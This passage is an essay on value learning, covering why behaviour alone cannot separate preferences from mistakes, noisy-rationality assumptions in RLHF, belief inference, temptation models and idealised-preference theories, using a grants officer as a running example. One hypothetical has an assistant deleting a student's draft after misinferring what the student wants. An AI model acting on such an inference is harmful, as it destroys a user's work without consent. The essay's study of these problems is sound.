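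The essay *Normative assumptions* considers whether a model could learn to discount unreliable answers from statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths. But the labels are also answers that people give, so the designer still has to decide whose to trust. The officer could label her own statements, which means trusting her to say when she is reliable, or the engineer could label them, which lets the engineer's opinions decide which of her statements count. The essay still recommends learning from what people say, with some premises chosen beforehand. One possible premise is that a decision people say they regret probably went against what they wanted.

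### What people already agree on

People often distinguish each other's mistakes from their preferences, which is an obvious objection to the theorem. A colleague who heard about the rowing club would say that the officer had made a mistake, and the officer would agree when she saw the register. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in this way. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, they conclude that people share normative assumptions that do not come from observation.

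*Normative assumptions* gives an example of such an assumption. A buyer who offers more for something after hearing an irrelevant high number seems biased, but a buyer who offers more because the seller has just complimented them in front of an audience seems rational. The change in price could be the same in both cases. People treat the first as a mistake because they don't believe anyone cares about random numbers, and they know that people care about public praise.

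An imitator could borrow these shared judgements, which would probably be enough for the rowing club. They help less where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which participants disagreed about which choice was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The officer and the engineer have this kind of disagreement about the home-town bonus. Shared judgements also come from ordinary life, so they may not extend to the unfamiliar situations that a powerful imitator could create.

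Armstrong (2019) goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* and argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation chosen by an observer, not a fact about the person. The theorem doesn't require this view. Someone who thinks there is a fact about whether the officer values her town can still accept that her behaviour doesn't reveal it.

### Assuming noisy rationality

Designers usually get around the theorem by assuming noisy rationality. The full formula for noisy rationality replaces e^Q with e^(βQ), where β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), noisy rationality is the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers.

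Getting β wrong does little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. If the officer picks the better of two grants 73% of the time, a designer who assumes β = 1 infers that she values it one point more than the other, and a designer who assumes β = 2 infers half a point, but both infer correctly which grant she prefers.

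The noise in her choices helps a designer learn how much better one grant is than the other. If she picked the better grant every time, the designer could learn only which one was better. A bias can also help a designer who knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whatever they want, whereas an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the designer can tell from the optimist's route which reward they prefer.

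A designer who is wrong about how a person plans can infer the wrong preferences from that person's behaviour. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A designer who assumes the student is noisily rational can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. A designer who assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards may do worse, and conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

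*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the errors a wrong planner causes. With unlimited data, assuming noisy rationality leads to the right decisions only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. In some settings with continuous actions, a tiny error in the planner can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that the error stays limited if the person behaves as if pursuing a reward function close to the true one, although no number of demonstrations removes it.

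*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes varying β so that choices likely to reflect a bias have less influence on the inferred reward. This could reduce the damage from a known bias, but the designer must first assume which choices are biased. A designer who distrusted the officer's choices about local groups would lower β for those choices, and the officer's loyalty would gradually disappear from the reward function.

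Economists make similar assumptions that affect their conclusions about welfare. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car taxes that inferred people's preferences from how they bought and traded cars, assuming that they acted rationally. It concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would make most citizens better off. Later purchases could test the study's predictions about what people would buy, but could not fully test whether they would be better off, because a model in which buyers overestimate how much they will enjoy a new car could predict the same purchases.

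### Learning a bias from tasks with known goals

If the designer already knows what someone is trying to do in some tasks, the designer can learn from those tasks how the person plans, and then use that to infer the person's goals in other tasks. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 with simulated demonstrators moving around small grids in which a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged risks. Each type also had a noisy version.

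The researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. The theorem still applies under this assumption, because a demonstrator who maximises a reward on every grid behaves just like one who minimises its negative on every grid. They therefore added a further assumption, which differed between two versions of their program. The first learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second had no known rewards, but started from a planner trained to be rational and adjusted it to fit the demonstrations.

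Each version was scored on how much of the available reward an agent could collect by pursuing the inferred reward function, and on how well the version predicted the demonstrator's moves on new grids.

| Source of the planner | Reward collected, average over all demonstrators | Moves predicted for the perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67% | 61% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 80% | 60% |
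| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learned, starting from rationality | 86% | 64% |
| Learned with no starting assumption | 3% | 72% |

The program with no starting assumption predicted behaviour best but collected almost no reward. It had found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the demonstrations well, but the reward function was useless.

Learning the planner worked better than assuming one, but the learned planner was a neural network that could only approximate real planning. For demonstrators who planned perfectly, an exact model of their planning collected 98% of the reward, compared with 87% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers still needed to combine data with what they already knew about human biases.

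Schwarzer and colleagues skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They prove that with enough data the network becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows. It came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' test. It can even learn from gestures or very poor attempts, as long as the training data contain the same kind of behaviour. Both methods need examples with known true rewards.

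The engineer could try something similar by giving the officer invented applications and asking her to score them only by people reached per pound. If she still adds five points to the first application she reads but none for her own town, the reading-order bonus probably comes from her planner and the town bonus from her reward function. If she still adds eight points for her town, that bonus looks more like a habit she can't switch off. But this test assumes she has adopted the goal she was given. She might think it a bad way to choose grants and quietly favour her town anyway.

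### A person who is still learning

Even a person with fixed preferences may make poor choices at first, because they are still learning what they like or what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person.

The first assumption is only that the person's average loss per decision, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by recommending whatever the person did last time. In the simplest setting, with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's, however long the record.

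The observer can't learn much more than which option is best. Someone who funds a playground every time may think playgrounds are worth 1 and everything else 0, or may think all projects are equally good. If no playground applies one year, the observer can't tell from the record what that person would want instead.

The second model assumes that the person is noisily rational and that their estimates of the reward get closer to the truth over time. The observer can then recover the whole reward function from how often the person chooses each option, because early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record. Suppose the officer picks at random between two kinds of grant for her first 100 decisions, then picks the better kind 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of one point. On average, the observer would infer a gap of about 0.9 after 1,000 decisions and 0.98 after 10,000.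 Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't fit this model exactly, since nobody estimates rewards perfectly.

Both models assume that experience eventually corrects the person, and the second guarantee applies only after the person has tried every option. The officer has never funded the rowing club, so she hasn't seen what it would do with a grant. An observer who ignored that condition would treat her refusals as the preference of someone who has finished learning.

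## What can show that a choice was a mistake

Behaviour alone cannot show which of the officer's habits are mistakes, so a designer needs some other sign. People ordinarily suspect a mistake when someone acts on a false belief, keeps abandoning their own plans, or chooses differently when the same options come in a different order. Any of these signs could supply the missing normative assumption, but each fails in some cases.

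### Acting on a false belief

In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, his action is rational given his belief, but it would be odd to say that he had a reason to drink petrol. Williams concludes that a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the action would satisfy it. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle only because he falsely believes it is gin, and drinking it won't satisfy his desire for gin.

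If a man wants gin and mistakes petrol for it, a clone of him would pour the petrol. An imitator that corrected his belief but kept his desire would look for gin. A false belief is the most persuasive sign of a mistake because correcting it leaves the person's aims alone.

The designer still has to find out what the person believes. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, show how a program can infer this from behaviour. They assume noisy rationality, but they calculate the value of an action from what the person expects it to do:

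Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over every situation s′ that might come next. T(s′|s,a) is the probability the person assigns to reaching s′ by taking action a in situation s, R is the reward for that step, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses the true probabilities for T, so it has to explain the petrol drinker's behaviour by his tastes or by noise.

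Like Shah and colleagues' method for learning biases, the program starts with tasks whose goals are known. It searches for the T that makes the person's actions most likely. With only one task, the program could explain anything the person did by assuming they expected every action to lead straight to the goal. Several tasks make this less likely, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's different behaviour in each.

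The program can then help with a new task without knowing the task's goal. It works out where the person expected an action to lead, then takes whichever action really leads there. If a player taps a thruster expecting to drift one metre, but a tap moves the craft three metres, the program fires the thruster for a third as long.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on 12 people playing a moon-landing game. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version, where the forces are weaker. With its help, they landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their *intended* actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25, while their agreement that it carried out their actions rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant.

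These results show that the inferred belief was useful, but not that the players held it. Someone who understands the physics but reacts too slowly might play the same way. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may know the true rules but plan with simpler ones because the true rules are too demanding. They assume that the belief stays fixed, which rules out the kind of learner Abdel Sadek and colleagues study.

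A designer could adapt the method to the rowing club by asking the officer to sort her files into registered and unregistered charities. Her goal is clear, so if she puts the club in the unregistered pile, she probably believes that it has lost its registration. But that belief may not be why she refuses the club. If she has also quarrelled with its treasurer, for example, she would still refuse it after seeing the register.

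### Misconceptions in the training data

Language models face this problem whenever many people share a false belief, such as the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. Lowering the temperature doesn't help if the myth is the most common answer. Giving more weight to people who know the subject could help, but the designer needs a way to identify them.

Correcting the myth is easy to justify, since most people who repeat it are trying to state a fact. But some users need the model to reproduce the myth, such as a novelist writing dialogue for a misinformed character or a pollster predicting how the public will answer a quiz.

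Training on people's ratings can bring the myth back, because a rater who believes it will prefer the answer that repeats it. Raters can also misjudge how capable the model they are training is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car drives less than perfectly, it may go over the edge, even though the rater was wrong only about its ability.

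In their model, a rater judges each action by how well things would go if the agent then behaved as the rater expects. The ideal expectation leads to the best policy the training can produce. If a rater's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by δ, training loses at most δ/(1 − γ) of return, where γ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 5. The proof assumes that raters make no random errors and that the trained policy follows every rating.

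Dandekar and colleagues then simulated raters and agents in a grid with cliffs. When the agent never moved at random, raters who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, while raters who thought it moved at random half the time produced 3.47. When the agent did move at random half the time, raters who knew this produced −7.36, while raters who thought it never did produced −8.45. But when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, raters who thought it never did produced a higher return (3.11) than accurate raters (1.47).

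The researchers also tested whether such beliefs affect real people's ratings. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each.

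People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive did (p = .015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, everyone rated the same clips, so a designer who treated the ratings as pure preferences would have inferred different values from the two groups.

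Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the agent currently does. They warn that showing clips becomes manipulation if the designer picks them to get the desired ratings.

### A patient who refuses blood

Suppose two patients will probably die without a blood transfusion, and both refuse one. The first believes that one bag of blood in ten carries HIV. The second is a Jehovah's Witness, whose religion teaches that the Bible forbids transfusions. A designer can tell them apart by asking whether they would accept blood that was certain to be free of infection. The Jehovah's Witness would still refuse, but the first patient would accept, and the hospital's test results would probably change her mind.

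The second patient's refusal also depends on a belief, namely that God commands it. If that belief is false, then by Williams's rule her desire to refuse may give her no reason to refuse. An atheist designer could therefore build an imitator that keeps her wish to live, deletes her belief and asks for the transfusion. This correction has the same form as replacing the petrol with gin.

But neither side can check whether her belief is true the way one can check what is in a bottle. Her belief is also connected to what she values. Williams counts loyalties and commitments among the motives that give people reasons, and part of her refusal may come from loyalty to her congregation and commitment to the life she has built around her faith. Asking what she would want without that faith means asking about a person with a different life. She may not know the answer, and her past behaviour won't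 show it.

Her doctor might insist that she has a reason to accept the blood regardless of what she cares about. Williams discusses a similar case, a man who needs medicine but has no interest in his health. If no false belief explains this, and no amount of thinking from his existing motives would change it, Williams says that the man has no reason of his own to take the medicine. Anyone who still says he has a reason is appealing to something outside his motives. An imitator built on that claim would no longer pursue the man's aims.

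A safer rule is to correct a belief only when the person's own way of checking would show it to be false. The officer trusts the register, so the rule allows the correction about the rowing club. The Witness doesn't regard a hospital as an authority on what God has commanded, so the rule leaves her refusal unchanged. One drawback is that the rule also prevents correcting a patient who thinks the hospital forges its infection figures.

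### Plans that people abandon

People often plan one thing and do another. Economists and psychologists explain some of these reversals by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Evans and colleagues use the discount factor 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k sets how steeply the value falls.

Suppose k is 1 and d is in days. Someone choosing between $100 now and $110 tomorrow values them at 100 and 110/2 = 55, and takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, their values are 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. When the 30th day comes, the person takes the $100. This can't happen with the fixed discount factor γ, because each day that passes multiplies the value of both payments by the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

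To infer what such a person wants, Evans and colleagues consider many possible people at once. Each has particular tastes, beliefs, a value of k and a level of random error. Some are naive, meaning that they don't foresee giving in to temptation, while others are sophisticated and plan around it. The program calculates how likely each possible person would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes's rule to update their probabilities:

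P(person | route) ∝ P(route | person) × P(person)

In an invented example, a doughnut shop is three minutes away and a café is two minutes beyond it. Eating at the shop is worth D, and eating at the café is worth C. With k = 1, the value of a meal d minutes away is divided by 1 + d. At the start, the shop is worth D/4 and the café C/6, so the diner sets out for the café if C is more than 1.5 times D. One minute from the shop, the shop is worth D/2 and the café C/4, so the diner goes in for a doughnut if C is less than twice D. A naive diner who heads for the café and ends up with a doughnut must therefore value eating at the café between 1.5 and 2 times as much as eating at the shop.

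A sophisticated diner with the same tastes would foresee this and might take a back street. If the trip to the café then takes six minutes, the café's value at the start is C/7, so the detour is worthwhile when C is more than 1.75 times D. The detour is useful evidence because the diner accepts a longer trip to avoid temptation.

But it isn't proof. If the back street also passes a closed noodle shop, the diner may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Evans and colleagues asked people to explain routes like these without giving them any background information. People suggested false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also gave them higher probabilities. This makes sense because temptation explains such a route only if the diner's tastes fall within a narrow range.

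The researchers also showed 50 people the three trips described earlier, two to the doughnut shop and one to the café. 54% thought the diner preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. With a margin of error of seven points, the 54% is hardly distinguishable from an even split. Even strong agreement between people and the model would show only that the model reasons about temptation as people do, not that either is right about the diner.

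### Whether the planner should overrule the tempted self

The model measures the diner's preferences before any discounting for delay. This is a normative assumption that favours what the diner wants when making plans over what they want when standing outside the doughnut shop.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes the case for trusting choices made in advance and the case for trusting choices made in the moment. Someone choosing in advance is at a distance from the reward and less likely to lose self-control. But someone choosing in the moment may appreciate the reward properly, while the planner over-intellectualises it. We cannot tell from the choices alone which view is correct.

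If the person is asked in advance which self to trust, the planner is judging its own decision. Bernheim and Rangel point out that any choice between the two decisions has to be made no later than the earlier one, so it is also made in advance. Asking the person to judge that answer raises the same problem again.

Later regret has the same weakness. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden imagine a man who buys cake in a cafeteria and regrets it when he looks in the mirror. If he had left his money at home and could afford only fruit, he might have regretted that while in the cafeteria. He cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures and being spontaneous, and the weight he gives to each depends on where he is.

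A person's advance choices can also conflict with each other. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) report in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often, whatever the time of delivery. An imitator that always followed advance choices would still have to decide between those made at different times of day.

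Addiction provides a better argument for the planner. Bernheim and Rangel cite neuroscientific evidence that repeated drug use damages the brain's system for predicting rewards, so that it malfunctions when the person sees things associated with the drug. They conclude that choices made around those cues are a poor guide to the person's welfare. The tempted person's choices are discounted because they rest on faulty information, and a planner's choices would be discounted too if they rested on faulty information.

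The officer might decide in January to keep £8,000 for an autumn project, then give it away in April after meeting a spring applicant. Her reversal shows only that her two decisions conflict. She may have been weak, or she may have learned something at the meeting that the January plan left out.

### Choices that depend on how the options appear

Bernheim and Rangel aim more broadly to measure welfare when choices conflict, without guessing at hidden preferences. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but shouldn't affect how anyone evaluates it. Examples are the order of the options, which one is the default, and when the person chooses.

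To help separate features of an option from ancillary conditions, they ask what changes when someone else makes the decision for the person. A red car is still red if a planner chooses it, so its colour belongs to the option. But it is no longer a car that the person chose in the morning, so the time of choosing can count as an ancillary condition.

They then say that x is unambiguously chosen over y if, under all the conditions that count, the person never picks y when x is available. This relation can't form a cycle, provided that the person's choice from all the options in the cycle counts as evidence. Suppose a were unambiguously chosen over b, b over c, and c over a. The person would have to pick something when offered all three, but they never pick b when a is available, c when b is available, or a when c is available.

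Suppose application A deserves 64 points, B deserves 61 and C deserves 70, and the officer adds five to whichever she reads first in the morning. She can fund only one. Between A and B, she picks A by 69 to 61 if she reads it first, but B by 66 to 64 if she reads that first, so neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. Between C and B, she picks C either way, by 75 to 61 or 70 to 66. The criterion therefore ranks any two applications more than five points apart and leaves closer ones undecided. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their criterion approaches the standard one as such inconsistencies shrink.

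To settle more cases, they propose discarding choices made under identifiably defective conditions, in which the person misunderstood the options because they missed or forgot something relevant, or wrongly predicted what an option would lead to. If someone chooses x after hearing a description and y after reading one, but the room was too dark to read in, only the choice of x should count. They define a mistake as a choice made under defective conditions that contradicts choices made under sound ones. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way and step in front of traffic they would have avoided if they had noticed it.

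This is a good test for an imitator because it relies on evidence other than the choice itself. A designer could check whether the officer had opened the budget before scoring an application. But often neither condition is defective. Someone might choose strawberry jam over any other single flavour, yet choose no jam when offered thirty. Bernheim and Rangel accept that either strawberry or no jam could be the person's best option from the thirty.

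Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and could sell it back. The median valuation was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling, although both groups could leave with the same things. If one person had both valuations, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but would not rank it against $5. The students understood the offer in both cases, so there is no obvious reason to discard either answer.

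### The objection to an inner rational agent

Many economists want an answer for the $5 as well. They use a method called preference purification, which tries to reconstruct what the person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists study the shell's faults in detail but take the inner agent's preferences for granted.

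They test the idea with Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his attention, knowledge, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he has no preference to discover, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever catches his eye. So his choice, like Joe's, can depend on the display.

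Psychology doesn't supply the missing preference either. Psychologists can explain why the display matters by saying only that people give more weight to what they notice. Infante and colleagues argue that calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to this explanation.

One could reply that psychologists do describe something like an inner agent, since many divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues answer that the slow system evolved later and may mainly support the fast one. Nobody has shown that the slow system could produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

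The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can learn about Joe's preferences without assuming he has an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is evidence that he prefers fruit. This is a reasonable inference about many people. Infante and colleagues respond that Hausman is treating Joe at the mirror as the real Joe, when even Joe's idea of his true self may depend on where he is.

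*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is about how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether the person's attitudes fit together. An economist who relies on structural rationality can look for a consistent version of someone's preferences without supposing that a perfect reasoner already holds them. This avoids positing an inner agent, but a person can often become consistent in more than one way, such as by valuing the mug at $3.12 in both situations or at $7.12 in both. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the dispute to whether economists adopt the axiom that what is good for a person stays the same across contexts or the axiom that the person's own choices are sovereign.

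The objection is much weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, which leaves hard cases undecided and so doesn't need a complete set of hidden preferences. It is also weaker where the error is clear. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who overpays for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing has probably made a mistake. Prices rank the tariffs objectively, as the register does for the rowing club, but nothing similar ranks cake and fruit.

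### Putting the signs together

A false belief alone can be enough to justify a correction. The designer needs to show that the belief is false, that the choice depends on it, and that the belief isn't part of what the person values. The rowing club case probably meets all three conditions once the officer has seen the register and changed her decision.

Conflicting choices are weaker evidence of a mistake, because they don't show which choice to keep. Suppose the officer gives an application 62 if she reads it first thing in the morning and 57 if she reads it after lunch. Her threshold for funding is 60, so an imitator that ignores the time of day still has to decide whether to fund it. The imitator would fund more groups than she does if it always used her morning standard, and fewer if it always used her afternoon standard.

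A second sign can help the designer choose between the two scores if it shows what went wrong. If the file log shows that she skips the appendices after lunch, the designer has a reason to discard the 57. If it shows that she reads everything at both times, neither score represents her judgment better than the other, so the designer could average the two or ask her.

Adding more conflicts doesn't help in the same way. The officer might score generously in the morning, abandon her January plans in April and respond to the order of the files, all because she gives too much weight to whatever is in front of her. Because these three signs would share one cause, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to three. And if she thinks a grants officer should give that weight to the person in front of her, the signs may not be evidence of a mistake at all.

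Her home-town bonus shows none of these signs. She knows which groups are local, readily admits to favouring them, and, as far as her files show, gives them the eight points in both the morning and the afternoon. This doesn't prove that the bonus is one of her values, since it could rest on an untested belief, such as that no other funder supports her town. The designer can check that belief. If it is true, or if she keeps the bonus after learning that it is false, the designer has no evidence of a mistake and should leave the bonus unchanged.

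## What a person would want if fully informed

The checks described so far gave a designer no reason to remove the grants officer's eight-point bonus for her own town. But she has seen little of the rest of the county, and if she knew every town as well as her own, she might drop the bonus or double it. Her idealised preference is what she would want if she had that knowledge. Many philosophers have argued that idealised preferences, rather than actual ones, determine what is good for a person or what the person has reason to do. If they are right, an imitator could serve the officer better by acting on her idealised preferences, even if she has never held them.

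### Four accounts of the ideal self

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tested desires one at a time. The person thinks about the relevant facts repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at moments when they bear on the desire. If the desire survives, it is rational. Suppose a man dreads all dogs because one bit him when he was four. If the dread fades as he keeps reminding himself how rarely dogs bite, it was irrational. The test is causal, so this holds even if he never concludes that his dread is unreasonable.

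Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, idealises the whole person. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with unlimited thought and imagination and complete, vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. A+ then considers what she would want A to want if she were about to be in A's place. Something is good for A if it satisfies an interest that A+ would pick out in this way.

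Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that Lonnie doesn't much like clear fluids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. Tad, a traveller in the same condition, drinks clear fluids and perks up. Railton holds that the facts about Lonnie's body and situation make the fluids good for him, and that these facts also explain the advice Lonnie-Plus would give. A designer therefore doesn't have to build Lonnie-Plus, because someone who understands dehydration can often work out what he would recommend.

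Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, where valuing something means wanting to want it. A smoker who wants a cigarette but does not want to want it does not value smoking. The ideal condition is imaginative acquaintance, which means picturing as fully as possible what it would be like for the thing to happen. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this requires an accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Lewis admits that his theory comes uncomfortably close to implying that different things would have been values if people had been built differently.

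In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Michael Smith argues that a person has reason to do what a well informed and fully rational version of them would want them to do in their actual, imperfect circumstances. This ideal self's desires meet every principle of reason and fit together as well as possible. Unlike the other three accounts, Smith's also requires that everyone's desires converge after idealisation, because otherwise they would be too arbitrary to justify anything.

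If that requirement held, it would hardly matter whose files an imitator learned from, because the officer's ideal self and the engineer's would want the same things. But Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, concedes that his original argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers who each make their views as coherent as they can and examine each other's premises. One ends up a utilitarian, and the other thinks that morality rests on principles people could agree to. To show that one of them reasoned from bad premises, we would already have to know what is desirable, which the reasoning was supposed to establish. Smith now argues for shared moral requirements from the nature of agency.

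The four accounts would have a designer look for different things when deciding whether to keep the officer's home-town bonus.

| Account | What the designer would need to know |
|---|---|
| Brandt | Whether her wish to favour the town would survive repeated, vivid thought about the facts |
| Railton | Whether a fully informed version of her would want her, as she is now, to favour it |
| Lewis | Whether she would want to want it after fully imagining the results of each grant |
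| Smith | Whether every fully rational person would want someone in her position to do it |

### Why the ideal self gives advice

The imitator should not simply do whatever the ideal self, A+, would do, for a reason Railton gives in a footnote. A+ already knows everything, so she presumably wants no more information for herself, but the actual person may badly need some.

A fully informed officer would never open the charity register, because she would already know that the rowing club was registered. An imitator that copied this habit without having her knowledge would stop checking the register. But the fully informed officer would advise the real officer to look the club up.

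Smith calls these two approaches the example model and the advice model. They also lead to different conclusions when the person has a weakness that the ideal self lacks. Suppose the officer is furious because an applicant has been rude to her. A perfectly calm version of her would phone him at once and settle the matter politely. If the real officer followed that example, she would probably shout at him. The calm version, knowing this, would advise her to wait until tomorrow.

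Many philosophers wanted an account in which a person's reasons can move that person to act, and the philosopher Robert Johnson objected that advice from somebody better need not move the person to act. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that the advisor is so closely tied to the actual person's psychology that her advice can only express that person's own reasons. Railton concedes that A+, the fully informed version of A, may be unable to set her own desires aside when she imagines being A, so idealising A may distort what it was meant to measure.

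### From correcting a belief to correcting a desire

Few people object when someone corrects their beliefs about how to get what they want. Lonnie wants to feel better and wrongly thinks milk will help. Correcting that belief doesn't change his aim, and the same was true of Williams's man with the petrol.

The argument for idealising begins with the premise that people can be wrong about what they want as well as about how to get it. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. She may want the marriage for its own sake rather than as a means to something else, so learning more about means would not correct her desire.

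The next premise is that her desire has the same kind of fault as Lonnie's belief. She wants the marriage she pictures, which isn't available. If false information is a reason to discount Lonnie's wish for milk, it is also a reason to discount her wish to marry, even though correcting it changes what she wants.

Missing information can distort what a person wants as much as false information can. In Sobel's example, someone has no desire for pineapple but would love it after trying it. Knowing a fact only in the abstract can be nearly as bad as not knowing it. A donor may know that a gift would save several lives but feel nothing until she pictures one of the people.

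The last premise is that there is no good place to stop adding relevant facts, because any fact the designer leaves out might have changed the person's mind. So what is good for people depends on what they would want if they knew, and could properly imagine, everything relevant.

Relying on people's present attitudes instead is unattractive because, as *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues, if disapproving of something is enough to make it wrong for you, you can never be mistaken and have no reason to reflect. Present desires can also fail for reasons unrelated to information. In Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness, illness or despair can leave people able to see what is good but with no desire to pursue it.

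The doubtful premise is that there is no place to stop. Each correction looks much like the one before, but together they could carry someone a long way from anything they now care about. A designer can check the early corrections with the person, as the officer can check the register, but nobody can check the result of learning everything. Railton hopes to work out that result gradually, since we are fairly confident about how a small change in belief would affect someone's desires, and a large change can be a series of small ones. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter, which he calls a big "if".

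More facts may also fail to settle conflicts between desires. Joe's imaginary counterpart SuperReasoner knew everything about the cake and the fruit and still had no preference between them. The officer could know exactly what each grant would achieve and still be torn between loyalty and need.

### Living every life

Full information about a life includes what it is like to live it. Sobel recalls an argument he made in 1994 about first kisses. A person could have had many different first kisses, but they can experience only one as someone who has never kissed anyone, so they can't try them all and compare.

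One possible fix is amnesia, where the person lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted this would produce a good judge, because remembering a sheltered life after fifty worldly ones might be nothing like living it, and the sudden return of so many memories could drive someone mad.

Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. What people can appreciate depends on their character. The officer would need a nun's faith to know what it is like to be a contented nun, and she would need a taste for risk to know what it is like to be a contented gambler, but that taste might make her unfit to be a nun. Someone who could appreciate both lives, and thousands of others, would have little in common with the officer, and it isn't obvious why the officer should accept that person's verdict.

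The best reply is to require less than full information. Lonnie doesn't need to live every possible life to learn that he should drink clear fluids, and the officer doesn't need to be a nun to choose between two youth clubs, since she could spend a week at each. People also learn a lot from those who have already tried something. These objections are therefore serious for anyone who defines a person's good as what the person would want with full information about every life. They matter much less for a designer who wants to inform a particular decision, but that designer has to decide which facts are relevant.

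David Velleman's 1988 reply to Brandt raises a problem that arises even with a single fact, because it can be presented in many ways. To help the officer compare the two youth clubs, a designer could show her how many young people each would reach, photographs of both halls on a Friday night, or a letter from one teenager in each town. These might all be accurate and still move her by different amounts, or even in different directions. Brandt wanted people to represent the facts vividly, but the photographs and the letters are both vivid, so his requirement doesn't settle which of them she should see.

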